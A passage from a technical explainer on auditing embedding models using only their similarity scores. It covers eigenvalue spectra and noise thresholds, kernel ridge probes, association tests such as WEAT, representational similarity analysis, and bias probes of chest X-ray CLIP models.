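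Their example is a tree of seven words, in which "organism" splits into "plant" and "animal", which split into "flower" and "tree", and "bird" and "fish". With the decay rate they fitted to real text, the five largest eigenvalues are about 3.47, 2.71, 1.80, 1.80 and 1.72. The eigenvector for 2.71 separates plants from animals, and the two for 1.80 separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. The eigenvector for 1.72 is another pattern that varies only with depth, so even this simple hierarchy has no clear drop after the fourth eigenvalue.

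Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on embeddings from word2vec, an older method that learns from which words appear near each other, and on the token vectors of Google's Gemma 2B language model. They drew many 15-word trees from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The leading eigenvectors matched the predicted ones much better than they did when the words were randomly relabelled. For Gemma, they first rescaled the embedding space to have equal variance in every direction. An auditor with only scores can't do this, but the results were similar without it.

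### Cycles and sequences

Suppose the score between two months halves with each step around the calendar, so that January scores 0.5 with February and December and 0.25 with March and November. The eigenvalues are 2.95, five pairs of equal values (1.98, 0.98, 0.61, 0.42 and 0.36), and a single 0.33. Centering removes the 2.95.

Each row of the matrix is the row above it shifted by one place, so the eigenvectors are pairs of waves around the year, as with the calendar distances in the previous section. The exception is the wave that alternates between 1 and −1 from month to month, which has no partner because the shifted wave would be zero at every month. The coordinates from the top pair put the months on a circle in calendar order, even if the auditor submitted them in random order. The waves in the next pair repeat twice a year, and adding one of them as a third coordinate bends the circle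 into a saddle.

The eigenvalues of an open sequence don't come in equal pairs. For twelve consecutive years whose similarity scores halve with each year of separation, the largest eigenvalues before centering are 2.76, 2.21, 1.65, 1.21 and 0.91. Karkada and colleagues derive the formula for open sequences when similarity falls exponentially. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they need not complete a whole number of cycles because the ends of the sequence don't meet.

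Two equal eigenvalues don't prove there is a cycle, because the crossed attributes in the table also produce a pair of 8s. The auditor has to plot the items on the two axes and check whether they form a ring or four clumps.

### Where these patterns come from

Karkada and colleagues trace the circle of months to how often words appear near each other in ordinary text. For two months, this depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Word2vec embeddings come close to reproducing the top eigenvectors of a normalized table of such counts, so a symmetry in the counts becomes a symmetry in the embeddings. When the researchers deleted all the month-to-month counts from Wikipedia's table, the months still formed a ring in 1,000-dimensional embeddings, because other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", carry the same information.

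*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends this to other symmetries. If a set of transformations leaves the counts unchanged, the branch of mathematics called representation theory determines which coordinates the embeddings can have. The data determine only the size of each eigenvalue, and so the order in which the patterns appear.

The main test uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Transposing every chord by the same interval should leave the counts for pairs of chords roughly the same, and so should an inversion that swaps major chords with minor ones. A table that obeys both symmetries exactly needs only 19 numbers instead of 300, and it explained 82% of the variation in the real table. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close. The theory predicts that the major chords form one circle and the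 minor chords another of the same size in the same plane. The embeddings matched this prediction with an average cosine of 0.98 per chord. The order around the circles was the circle of fifths, in which each chord is seven semitones above the last. The same structure appeared inside ChordBERT, a small neural network trained on chord sequences.

For points on a sphere, the theory predicts groups of three, five and seven equal eigenvalues. Storan and colleagues examined how Mistral Large 2, a language model, represents 188 stars and constellations. The first four axes mostly matched the group of three, and the extra one, at the top, mainly separated stars from constellations. The next four mostly matched the group of five. A real model therefore can't be expected to show the exact group sizes, and the researchers note that many families of words will have no such symmetry.

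An auditor can check a text model's scores by looking for a circle in the scores for the twelve months. If there is no sign of one, something may be wrong with the scores or with the way the auditor submitted the words. One possible cause is "May", which is also a verb. Karkada and colleagues left it out when they plotted the circle from the edited Wikipedia counts.

### The noise edge

Random errors in the scores can raise eigenvalues as well as lower them. For independent errors with standard deviation σ, the error matrix for n items has eigenvalues ranging from −2σ√n, as given earlier, to 2σ√n, the noise edge. For 100 items and σ = 0.1, the noise edge is 2.

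A real pattern adds a separate eigenvalue only if its signal β exceeds σ√n, half the noise edge. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, and Ferreira and Metz (2026), in *BBP transition and the leading eigenvector of the spiked Wigner model*, both give the formulas for large matrices. Above the threshold, the separate eigenvalue is at β + σ²n/β, and the squared cosine between its eigenvector and the true pattern is 1 − σ²n/β². Below the threshold, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge and its eigenvector is uncorrelated with the pattern.

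The threshold for the 100 documents in four languages is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The table shows the eigenvalues, measured from the background 1 − w, as the scores within a language get closer to those across languages.

| Contrast (w − b) | Group signal | Eigenvalue above the background | Squared cosine with the true pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.5 | 7.63 | 0.98 |
| 0.06 | 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 0.03 | 0.75 | None beyond the edge at 2 | 0 |

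The second row would be hard to judge in practice. With 100 items, the largest noise eigenvalue varies by about 0.06 between draws, so 2.17 is not far outside the range that noise can produce.

More data can bring a faint pattern above the threshold. The signal grows in proportion to n and the noise only in proportion to √n, so k equal groups become visible when n exceeds (kσ/(w − b))². For a contrast of 0.03, this is about 178 documents. Alternatively, the auditor can submit the same 100 documents several times and average the scores. Four repeats halve σ, which lowers the threshold to 0.5 and makes the signal of 0.75 visible. Using 400 documents would give the same ratio of signal to threshold, 1.5, but as long as the errors are independent, repeating queries needs fewer scores, 19,800 instead of 79,800.

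This threshold applies to groups that the auditor hasn't identified in advance. If the auditor already knows each document's language, a contrast of 0.03 is easy to detect. There are 1,200 pairs within languages and 3,750 between them, so score noise gives the difference between the two averages a standard error of about 0.003.

### Estimating the edge from the scores

The formula 2σ√n assumes that every score is equally noisy. Ferreira and Metz calculate where the edge and the threshold move when some items have noisier scores than others. The threshold can go up or down. In one family of examples, uneven noise made the signal easier to detect than the standard formula suggests.

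Badly measured items can also produce eigenvalues that look like structure. If one document's 99 scores are each randomly 0.5 too high or too low, the errors create eigenvalues near 5 and −5. The eigenvector for the positive one puts about half of its squared weight on that document, while the eigenvector for a real group of 25 would not be so concentrated. The large negative eigenvalue also suggests measurement error.

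An auditor can avoid most of these assumptions by collecting the whole matrix twice. Taking half the difference between the two matrices cancels the true scores and leaves only noise. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, this noise has the same distribution as the noise in the average of the two matrices. The largest eigenvalue of the half-difference therefore estimates the noise edge for the average, even when some items are noisier than others.

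Even with exact scores, the eigenvalues for unrelated items are spread out, because unrelated unit vectors in d dimensions are not quite perpendicular. Their cosines vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For n items with n smaller than d, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts the eigenvalues between (1 − √(n/d))² and (1 + √(n/d))². With 100 items in 400 dimensions, this range is 0.25 to 2.25, although the vectors contain no groups. Repeating the queries doesn't narrow the range, because it comes from the embeddings and not from errors in the scores.

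Bandeira and colleagues illustrate the law with 1,000 random points in 500 dimensions. When the variance is equal in every direction, the eigenvalues divided by the number of points stay below about 2.91. When they gave one direction 2.5 times the variance of the others, a separate eigenvalue appeared near the predicted 3.33. When they gave it only 1.5 times the variance, the eigenvalue histogram looked the same as for pure noise.

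Parallel analysis, the shuffling method that Karasan tested, is a common way to set the cut-off, but it needs the individual coordinates of the embeddings. An auditor with only scores can instead simulate random unit vectors, setting their dimension d to an estimate of the effective dimension.

### Which eigenvectors to trust

An eigenvalue can stand clear of the noise while its eigenvector is still unreliable. The Davis–Kahan theorem gives a guarantee that depends on the spectral gap. In the version by Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, the angle θ between the true eigenvector and the one computed from noisy scores satisfies

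sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖/gap.

Here ‖E‖ is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of the error matrix, and the gap is the distance from the eigenvector's true eigenvalue to the nearest other one.

For example, suppose 100 documents fall into two languages with a group signal of 7.5, and the error matrix has size 2. The bound is 4/7.5 = 0.53, so the computed eigenvector is within about 32 degrees of the true one. For purely random errors, the formula from the last table predicts only about 8 degrees. The Davis–Kahan bound is looser because it covers every possible error of that size, including errors that line up with the pattern. A service that adjusts scores differently for each language could produce such errors.

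An auditor doesn't know the true gap. But the theorem holds for any two symmetric matrices, so the auditor can swap their roles and use the gap in the observed matrix.

Yu and colleagues show with an example that the constant 2 can't be improved. If the true eigenvalues are 3 and 1, an error of size 1 can turn both into 2. Every direction in the plane is then an eigenvector, so the computed one may be at right angles to the true one.

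The same problem arises when eigenvalues are nearly equal. Suppose the crossed attributes have signals of 7.5 for language and 7.3 for topic. The gap is 0.2, so the bound on the sine is 4/0.2 = 20, which guarantees nothing because a sine never exceeds 1. The computed eigenvector may be an equal mixture of the two attributes, with a large positive weight on English law documents, a large negative weight on French medical ones, and almost nothing on the rest. The noise determines that mixture, so the axis would not represent a separate attribute that an auditor could name.

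The plane spanned by the two axes is much more reliable, because a gap of 7.3 separates it from the background. Yu and colleagues give a version of the bound for whole subspaces, which allows for any rotation within them. Nava and Wyart compared subspaces because branches at the same level of a tree have equal eigenvalues, which leaves the individual axes undetermined. Labelled documents can show which directions in the plane correspond to language and topic.

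Adding items that follow the same pattern makes the eigenvectors more reliable, because the gap between eigenvalues grows faster than the noise. Karkada and colleagues use this to explain why the ring of months remained after the deletion. In their model, both the eigenvalues and the gaps between pairs grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while deleting the counts for twelve months changes only 144 entries.

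### Small groups and gradual declines

Unequal group sizes can hide groups. Suppose the 100 documents include 91 in English and three each in French, Danish and Greek, with the same scores as before. The contrast between English and the other languages has a signal of about 3.3, while the contrasts among the three small languages have signals of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. With σ = 0.1, these smaller signals are below the threshold of 1, so the auditor sees one separate eigenvalue and concludes that there are two groups.

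The auditor can find the others by splitting the data. The visible eigenvector roughly separates the nine non-English documents from the English ones. If the auditor analyzes the similarity matrix of those nine alone, the threshold falls to 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and the signal is still 0.9, so the three languages should now be visible. Submitting more documents in each rare language would be more reliable, but the auditor would first have to suspect that those languages matter.

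Many spectra have no clear gap because the patterns' strength declines gradually. Fleig (2026), in *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features*, works out the eigenvalues when the mth hidden feature has a variance proportional to m^(−α). In a simulation with α = 1.1, a few of the strongest features produced separate eigenvalues and the rest merged into a continuous slope. Adding as much noise as signal hid the lower part of the slope and left fewer separate eigenvalues.

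Fleig's data have a few separate eigenvalues but no groups, so separate eigenvalues alone are not evidence of groups. He proposes the model as a baseline, so that only departures from its predictions count as further structure. There is also no natural place to stop counting eigenvalues. With α = 1.1, the variances of the first two features are 1 and 0.47, while those of the tenth and eleventh are 0.079 and 0.072. An error of size 0.01 barely affects the first eigenvector, for which the Davis–Kahan bound is about 0.04. For the tenth, the bound is about 2.5, which is too large to guarantee anything.

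### More features than dimensions

In the examples so far, each pattern has its own directions. But neural networks often represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) shows what we can learn from the eigenvalues in that case.

The example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" point to the corners of an equilateral triangle in one plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. The cosines are −0.5 between any two hand signs, −1 between heads and tails, and 0 between a hand sign and a coin side. The similarity matrix has eigenvalues 2, 1.5, 1.5, 0 and 0. Each non-zero eigenvalue is the number of features that share a subspace divided by the dimension of that subspace, which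 is 2/1 for the coin sides and 3/2 for the hand signs. There is therefore half a dimension per coin side and two-thirds of a dimension per hand sign.

Reordering the features scrambles the rows of the matrix but leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so the auditor doesn't need to know which features belong together. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue 2 have nonzero weights only on heads and tails, and those with eigenvalue 1.5 only on the hand signs. Ivanov and colleagues use this to measure how much of each feature's squared length falls in each eigenspace, the space spanned by the eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue. They warn that two models can have similar spectra but spread their individual features over the eigenspaces very differently.

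The theory starts from the model's weights, where each column belongs to one feature. An auditor can compute the same quantities from similarity scores, but the same interpretation applies only if each test item activates a single feature, and a sentence about a game of rock-paper-scissors probably activates hundreds.

Researchers have used gradient-based similarity scores to count features in small networks. The empirical neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how similarly small weight changes would affect a network's outputs on two inputs. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) applies it to a one-hidden-layer network that adds numbers modulo 29. The kernel's eigenvalue spectrum has two sharp drops, each after a block of 56 eigenvalues.

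The known solution predicts this number. The network represents each input by waves with 14 different frequencies. Each frequency needs a sine and a cosine, which makes 28 features for each of the two inputs and 56 for both. The first block matches these features, and the second matches the 56 waves for the sum and the difference of the inputs. According to the accompanying post, *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, the first cliff was there before training began. The second appeared around the 90th pass through the training data, when the network suddenly started to get unseen sums right. In toy models of superposition, the two cliffs matched the number of features the network could reconstruct and the total number of features in the data.

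The post describes its results as preliminary and proposes testing the method next on small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The method also needs gradients for every input, which an auditor with only similarity scores doesn't have. An auditor who sees two sharp drops in the eigenvalues of a cosine matrix can't assume that they indicate the number of features in the same way.

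### Equal spectra, different content

Eigenvalues describe the shape of the arrangement but not which item is where. *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) proves with a small example that two representations can have identical spectra even though only one contains the property of interest.

Suppose eight items cover every combination of three properties, t, a and b, each equal to 1 or −1. The auditor cares about t, which might be an applicant's gender, while a and b might be the language and layout of the CV. Model A represents each item as (t, a)/√2 and model B as (a, b)/√2. In both models, the embeddings are unit vectors that average to zero. Both similarity matrices have eigenvalues 4, 4 and six zeros, so any measure that depends only on the eigenvalues, including the effective dimension, is the same for both. Yet a linear classifier can recover t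 without error from model A's embeddings, and no classifier can do better than chance with model B's.

The eigenvectors tell the models apart once the auditor knows the label of each item. The steps are:

1. Write the labels as a list y of eight numbers, with squared length 8.
2. Take the inner product of y with each of the two eigenvectors for the eigenvalue 4, scaled to length 1.
3. Square the two results, add them and divide by 8.

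For model A, the eigenvectors can be t/√8 and a/√8. Their inner products with y are √8 and 0, so the result is 8/8 = 1, which means the two eigenvectors together account for the whole label. For model B, the eigenvectors can be a/√8 and b/√8. Both inner products with y are 0, so the result is 0. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, the software might instead return mixtures such as (t + a)/4 and (t − a)/4 for model A. Each of these accounts for half the label, so the total is still 1.

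Vivekananda and colleagues also trained image models with three objectives and measured their effective ranks with an entropy-based count, which had a maximum of 192. Two of the models had effective ranks of about 39 and 27, and linear probes on their embeddings classified 3.2% and 3.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The third had an effective rank of 175 and reached 7.0%, but it was slightly worse than one of the others at recognizing textures. The models were very weak after short training runs, and each objective had only two runs, so the proof is better evidence than the experiment.

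Some match between labels and eigenvectors will occur by chance. If the auditor keeps ten eigenvectors from the centered matrix of 100 items, they will explain about 10% of the variation in a random label.

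## Testing whether a named property is encoded

Matching labels to the leading eigenvectors finds a property only if the property accounts for much of the variation among the test items. A researcher with full access would normally train a linear probe instead, which can detect properties that account for much less of the variation. An auditor with accurate inner products can train the same probe and get the same predictions.

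### A linear probe from scores alone

Let x₁ to xₙ be the hidden embeddings of n items, and y₁ to yₙ the labels that the auditor has given them. A linear probe predicts an item's label as w·x, the inner product of its embedding with a list of weights w. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimize

Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + r|w|²,

where the penalty r, a positive number, discourages large weights.

The auditor can't write down w, which has one entry for each entry of the hidden embeddings. But the best w is always a weighted sum of the labelled embeddings, because any part of w at right angles to all of them would add to the penalty without changing a single prediction for the labelled items. Writing w = Σαᵢxᵢ, with one weight α per item, leaves only inner products in the problem. If K is the similarity matrix of the labelled items, the solution is

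α = (K + rI)⁻¹y,

and the prediction for a new item x is Σαᵢ(xᵢ·x). This method is called kernel ridge regression.

Columbia University's *Machine learning lecture slides* (2020) reach the same result through a matrix identity. If X is the matrix whose columns are the labelled embeddings, then

(XX′ + rI)⁻¹X = X(X′X + rI)⁻¹.

The identity can be checked by multiplying both sides by XX′ + rI on the left and X′X + rI on the right, which turns each side into XX′X + rX. Multiplying the left side of the identity by y gives the weights in the form someone with the embeddings would use. Multiplying the right side by y gives the same weights in terms of the similarity matrix K = X′X.

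Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a face model encodes glasses. Photo p shows a person with glasses and has the label 1, photo q shows a person without glasses and has the label −1, and the two photos have a cosine of −0.6. With a penalty of r = 0.4, the matrix K + rI has 1.4 on its diagonal and −0.6 off it, which gives α = (0.5, −0.5). A new photo has a cosine of 0.8 with p and 0 with q, so the prediction is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.4, which is positive and therefore classifies the photo as showing glasses.

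Suppose the hidden embeddings are p = (1, 0), q = (−0.6, 0.8) and, for the new photo, (0.8, 0.6). Ridge regression on these vectors gives w = (0.8, −0.4), and the prediction is again 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.4.

Probes usually have an intercept as well. The auditor can include one by subtracting the average label from the labels, centering K, and making the matching correction to the new item's scores. Harvey and colleagues point out that rotating or shifting all the embeddings doesn't affect the accuracy of a ridge probe with an intercept. The auditor therefore doesn't need to know the embeddings' orientation.

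A real audit needs far more than two photos. With 1,000 labelled CVs, the auditor might train on 500 and test on the other 500. This takes 124,750 scores among the training CVs and 250,000 between the training and test CVs, but none among the test CVs. The auditor can check for any other labelled property with the same scores, because only the labels y change.

### What can weaken the probe

With inner-product scores, the auditor's probe is equivalent to one trained on the model's output embeddings, but not to one trained on earlier layers, which may encode properties that the output doesn't.

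A probe trained on cosine similarities is equivalent to a probe on embeddings rescaled to length 1, so it misses anything encoded only in the lengths. For example, if short documents have the embedding (1, 0) and long ones (3, 0), a probe on the original embeddings separates them perfectly, but every cosine is 1. Rescaling can also help. If a property holds exactly when an embedding is within ten degrees of some direction, a single threshold on the cosine with that direction identifies it, whatever the embedding's length.

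If each of a new item's scores has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the prediction's error has standard deviation σ√(Σα²). In the glasses example, a σ of 0.1 gives an error of 0.07 in a prediction of 0.4. A larger penalty makes the α's smaller, which reduces this error. The penalty r must also be larger than the size of the most negative eigenvalue of K. For example, if K has an eigenvalue of −0.4 and r is 0.4, K + rI has no inverse.

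An image-text service gives no scores between images, but the auditor can still train a probe on images. An image's scores against a fixed list of captions are linear functions of its embedding, so the auditor can use them as input to a linear probe. If the caption embeddings span the whole embedding space, this probe can detect any property that a linear probe on the image embeddings could, although the same regularization penalty will have a different effect.

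### Nonlinear probes

Some properties have no linear readout. Suppose four items lie at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees on a circle, and a property holds only for those at 0 and 180. The linear probe with labels 1, −1, 1 and −1 predicts 0 for every possible item, because opposite items have the same label and their contributions cancel.

Replacing each cosine s with (1 + s)² solves this. According to the Columbia slides, the new score is an inner product between longer vectors that include the squares and pairwise products of the original entries. A linear probe on those vectors is therefore a quadratic probe on the embeddings. In the example, a new item at 10 degrees has cosines of 0.98, 0.17, −0.98 and −0.17 with the four labelled items. With a penalty of 0.5, the quadratic probe predicts 0.75, which correctly groups the new item with those at 0 and 180 degrees.

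An auditor can build a Gaussian kernel from the cosines in the same way. Probes that use this kernel are more flexible than linear ones and fit chance patterns more easily, so testing them on held-out items is especially important. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels shows how well a probe does by chance.

### Association tests

Association tests are simpler, because they only compare average similarity scores between sets of words or images. Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, in 2017. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair up concepts. A typical WEAT has two sets of target words, X (male names) and Y (female names), and two sets of attribute words, A (career words) and B (family words). The association of a word w is its average cosine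 with A minus its average cosine with B:

s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b).

The effect size divides the difference between the two groups of targets by the standard deviation of s over all the target words:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).

Suppose John and Paul have associations of 0.10 and 0.06, and Amy and Joan have associations of 0.02 and −0.02. The group means are 0.08 and 0, the standard deviation of all four associations is 0.045, and d is about 1.8. If all four associations were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.8, so an auditor should report the difference in average scores as well. The usual labels, under which 0.8 is a large effect, can also mislead, because d can't exceed 2.

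The p-value is the share of all equal splits of the target words that give a difference at least as large as the real one. Four names can be split into two pairs in only six ways, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/6. With eight names in each group, there are 12,870 splits.

The test suits an auditor with a small budget because it takes only 256 scores with eight words in each of the four sets. It also works if the service multiplies every cosine by a constant or adds a constant to every cosine, because neither changes d.

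### What an association test can miss

The numerator of d equals (x̄ − ȳ)·(ā − b̄), where each letter with a bar is the average of one set's unit-length embeddings. The test therefore measures the difference between the two groups only along the direction from family words to career words. If the groups are far apart but their difference is at right angles to that direction, d is zero.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, show that this gap matters in practice. They examined two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings. One removes the component along the direction from "she" to "he" from the existing embeddings of gender-neutral words. The other trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in a single entry, which users can then drop. Both greatly reduce bias as measured along the gender direction.

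Gonen and Goldberg then sorted the corrected embeddings of the 1,000 words that were most biased before the first correction into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction and about 50% for guessing. A Gaussian-kernel classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. After the second correction, the clusters matched 85.6% of the time and the classifier was 96.5% accurate.

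The correction moved "nurse" away from explicitly female words but left it close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Association tests that used first names instead of words like "girl" and "her" also remained statistically significant. The words tested were strongly biased, so the figures would probably be lower for ordinary vocabulary. Both the clustering and the classifier need only the distances between words, so an auditor with similarity scores could have found the remaining bias.

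### Association tests on newer models

Embeddings often vary much more in a few directions than in all the others, which can distort an association test. Suppose the two groups of names differ by 0.2 along a direction that reflects how common a word is, and by 0.05 along one that reflects career and family. The two groups of attribute words differ by −0.1 and 0.2 along the same directions. The difference in associations is then 0.2 × (−0.1) + 0.05 × 0.2 = −0.01, which is negative only because of word frequency.

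In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) ran ten standard tests on seven models before and after whitening, which subtracts the average embedding and then rescales the space so that it varies equally in every direction. They estimated the rescaling from up to 100,000 texts or words per model. Of the 70 results, 12 stopped being statistically significant and 10 became significant. Eight of the 12 were tests of racial bias. On a test of whether musical instruments are more pleasant than weapons, GPT-2's score went from −0.87, the opposite of human attitudes, to 1.05, which agrees with them.

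Whitening clearly helped GPT-2, in which pairs of random texts had an average cosine of 0.997. It raised the correlation between the model's cosines and human ratings of word similarity from 0.26 to 0.62. The case is weaker for SimCSE, the family in the study trained specifically to compare sentences. Whitening hardly changed its correlation with the word ratings. For one of the two SimCSE models, it lowered the correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity from 0.84 to 0.79. For the other, it cut the effect for instruments and weapons from 1.47 to 0.15, which looks more like lost information than a corrected bias.

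None of the seven models is newer than 2021, so the study doesn't show how often results would change for current commercial embeddings. To whiten from scores alone, an auditor would need to score more reference texts than the embeddings have dimensions, reconstruct the texts' coordinates by classical scaling, and rescale them. A result that holds with and without whitening deserves more trust than one that depends on the choice. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) describes another approach, projecting the embeddings onto the few directions that carry the relevant meaning before measuring bias.

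Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 association tests on each of 131 CLIP image-text models. The tests measured whether flowers, musical instruments, women, European Americans and young people were closer to pleasant words or images than their counterparts. In 79% of the 3,406 results, the effect was in the direction the researchers expected from human attitudes. The training dataset was the strongest predictor of effect size, and the model's architecture and size had no significant effect.

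On average, the models associated pleasant things with younger people in text-only tests but with older people in image-only tests. Replacing the pleasant and unpleasant words with a set that people had rated reduced the variance of effect sizes in the text-only tests by 34%. An auditor shouldn't assume that results from text hold for images, or that results from one word list hold for another.

What these scores predict is less clear. Ghate and colleagues found that models with larger flower–insect and instrument–weapon effects tended to be more accurate on 35 image tasks, but the correlations for race and age were mostly insignificant. Accuracy on those tasks also doesn't measure harm. *POLAR* (2026), which applies association tests to individual social media users, cites earlier criticism that such bias scores can be unstable or only loosely connected to harm in practice.

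### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists developed to compare brain activity with models of it, uses the whole similarity matrix. The auditor writes down the matrix a hypothesis predicts and measures how well it correlates with the observed one. For the hypothesis that a model encodes gender, the predicted matrix might have a 1 for every pair of CVs from people of the same gender and a 0 for every other pair. The method can also test hypotheses that a single label can't express, such as that similarities between languages follow their family tree.

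Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend correlating the ranks of the entries instead of their values. This helps an auditor because the result doesn't change if the service rescales its scores with an unknown increasing function. When the predicted matrix has many tied entries, as the one for gender does, they recommend Kendall's tau-a, because other rank correlations tend to favour oversimplified hypotheses.

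To get a p-value, the auditor has to shuffle the items, because pairs that share an item are not independent. The correct procedure is:

1. Compute the correlation between the entries above the diagonal of the two matrices.
2. Put the items of one matrix in a random order, moving each item's row and column together.
3. Recompute the correlation, and repeat thousands of times.
4. Report the share of these correlations, counting the original, that are at least as high as the original.

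Shuffling pairs can make a chance match look like very strong evidence. Suppose a model compares 20 CVs purely by layout, giving 0.8 to pairs with the same layout and 0.6 to all other pairs. Ten CVs are from women and ten from men, and each of the two layouts is used in ten CVs. By chance, eight women and two men use the first layout. The correlation between a pair's similarity score and whether the two CVs are from people of the same gender is 0.32. If the auditor shuffles the 190 pairs as though they were independent, the p-value is about 1 in 100,000. Shuffling the 20 CVs instead gives a p-value of 0.023, because about one in 43 random assignments of layouts would match gender at least this closely.

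Even the correct p-value can't show that the model encodes gender. If women prefer the first layout and the model responds only to layout, a larger sample will still make the correlation with gender more significant. Comparing versions of the same CV that differ only in gender or only in layout would separate the two.

Nili and colleagues note that six items can be ordered in only 720 ways, which is too few, and their software requires at least 20 items for the permutation test. The limit is tighter for a yes-or-no property because many orders produce the same matrix. Six items can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value can't be below 0.1. An auditor who tests many properties also needs to correct for the number of tests.

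The p-value applies only to the items in the test. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (*Statistical inference on representational geometries*, 2023) estimate how much the correlation would vary with new items by resampling the items with replacement and leaving out pairs made up of two copies of the same item.

### How a readable property can have a low correlation

A linear probe can read a property without error even when the property's correlation in representational similarity analysis is very low. Suppose a model encodes 100 independent yes-or-no properties equally strongly, each along its own direction. A linear probe can read any of them perfectly, but if the auditor centers the similarity matrix and correlates all its entries with the matrix predicted by one property, the correlation is only 0.1. In general, if a property has a direction to itself, the correlation is the property's share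 of the total variance multiplied by the square root of the effective dimension, which here is 0.01 × 10.

A correlation of 0.1 can still be highly significant, because with 1,000 items, shuffling would rarely produce a correlation above 0.005. But the shuffling test could easily miss a property that is fainter or tested on fewer items. Factorization, covered in the next section, is more sensitive to such properties, and *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) compares its statistical power with that of the shuffling test.

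Harvey and colleagues prove that linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), the correlation between all the entries of two centered similarity matrices, equals the average agreement between the best linear readouts from the two representations. The average is over random target properties whose values for different items are uncorrelated, and the readouts have a penalty on the size of their weights. If the penalty is on the size of the readout's output instead, the same average gives a measure based on canonical correlations, which doesn't favour high-variance directions.

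An average over random properties is weak evidence about any particular one. Suppose a second model shares 99 properties with the model that has 100, but encodes something unrelated in place of gender. Their CKA is 0.99, yet no linear probe can read gender from the second model's embeddings. Harvey and colleagues also show that if two representations nearly coincide after the best rotation, their readouts must nearly agree on average. The reverse is guaranteed only when the difference between the two similarity matrices has a low effective dimension.

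Their results cover linear readouts. An auditor who cares about one property still has to train a probe for it.

### When an audit finds nothing

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, show how easily an audit can miss a property. They studied six image-text models for chest X-rays and used three kinds of classifier to predict patients' race, sex and age from the image embeddings: a linear probe; k-nearest neighbours, which predicts a patient's group from the most similar images; and a small neural network with one hidden layer, which can learn nonlinear patterns. They kept all of a patient's images in the same data split, so no classifier could succeed by recognizing someone from the training set.

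The table shows the results for race, measured by average area under the curve (AUC). For two groups, the AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Biovil | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Biovil-t | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
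| MedImageInsight | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| CheXzero | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Using nearest neighbours, the researchers found almost no trace of race in five of the six models, but with a neural network they found it in all six. They also plotted the embeddings along their two leading directions and coloured the points by race, sex and age. The plots showed no clear pattern, even for sex, which the neural network predicted with an AUC of at least 0.86 for every model.

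Nearest neighbours can miss an encoded property, as in the model with 100 equally strong properties. An item's nearest neighbour among 1,000 other random items typically agrees with it on only about 66 of the 100. Copying the neighbour's label for a given property is therefore right about two-thirds of the time, although a linear probe could be right every time. For a property weaker than the others, the neighbour's label would be little better than chance.

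The linear results are harder to interpret. Biovil's AUC of 0.45 is below chance, and MedCLIP's linear probe was worse than nearest neighbours at predicting sex (0.59 against 0.71). Some of these failures may be due to how the researchers trained the probes, which required tuning a learning rate. Ridge regression has no learning rate to tune because a formula gives its solution directly.

Sourget and colleagues caution that finding race in the embeddings doesn't prove that the models use it to detect disease. In their tests, accuracy differed clearly between age groups, but the gaps between racial groups were mostly smaller.

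An auditor with accurate cosines can run the nearest-neighbour and linear tests, and replace the neural network with a Gaussian-kernel probe. The nearest-neighbour test needs only rankings, so it may be the only option for an auditor of a "more like this" panel. A negative result from it is very weak evidence. Before reporting that a model doesn't encode a property, an auditor should at least try a linear and a nonlinear probe, then check that the same probes can find a faint property the model is known to encode.

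The report should also state how large an effect the audit could have missed. If a probe gets 51% of 400 held-out items right, with two equally common labels, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the probe's true accuracy could plausibly be as high as 56%. A better probe, or the same one trained on more labelled items, might do better.

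## Discovering dimensions that nobody named in advance

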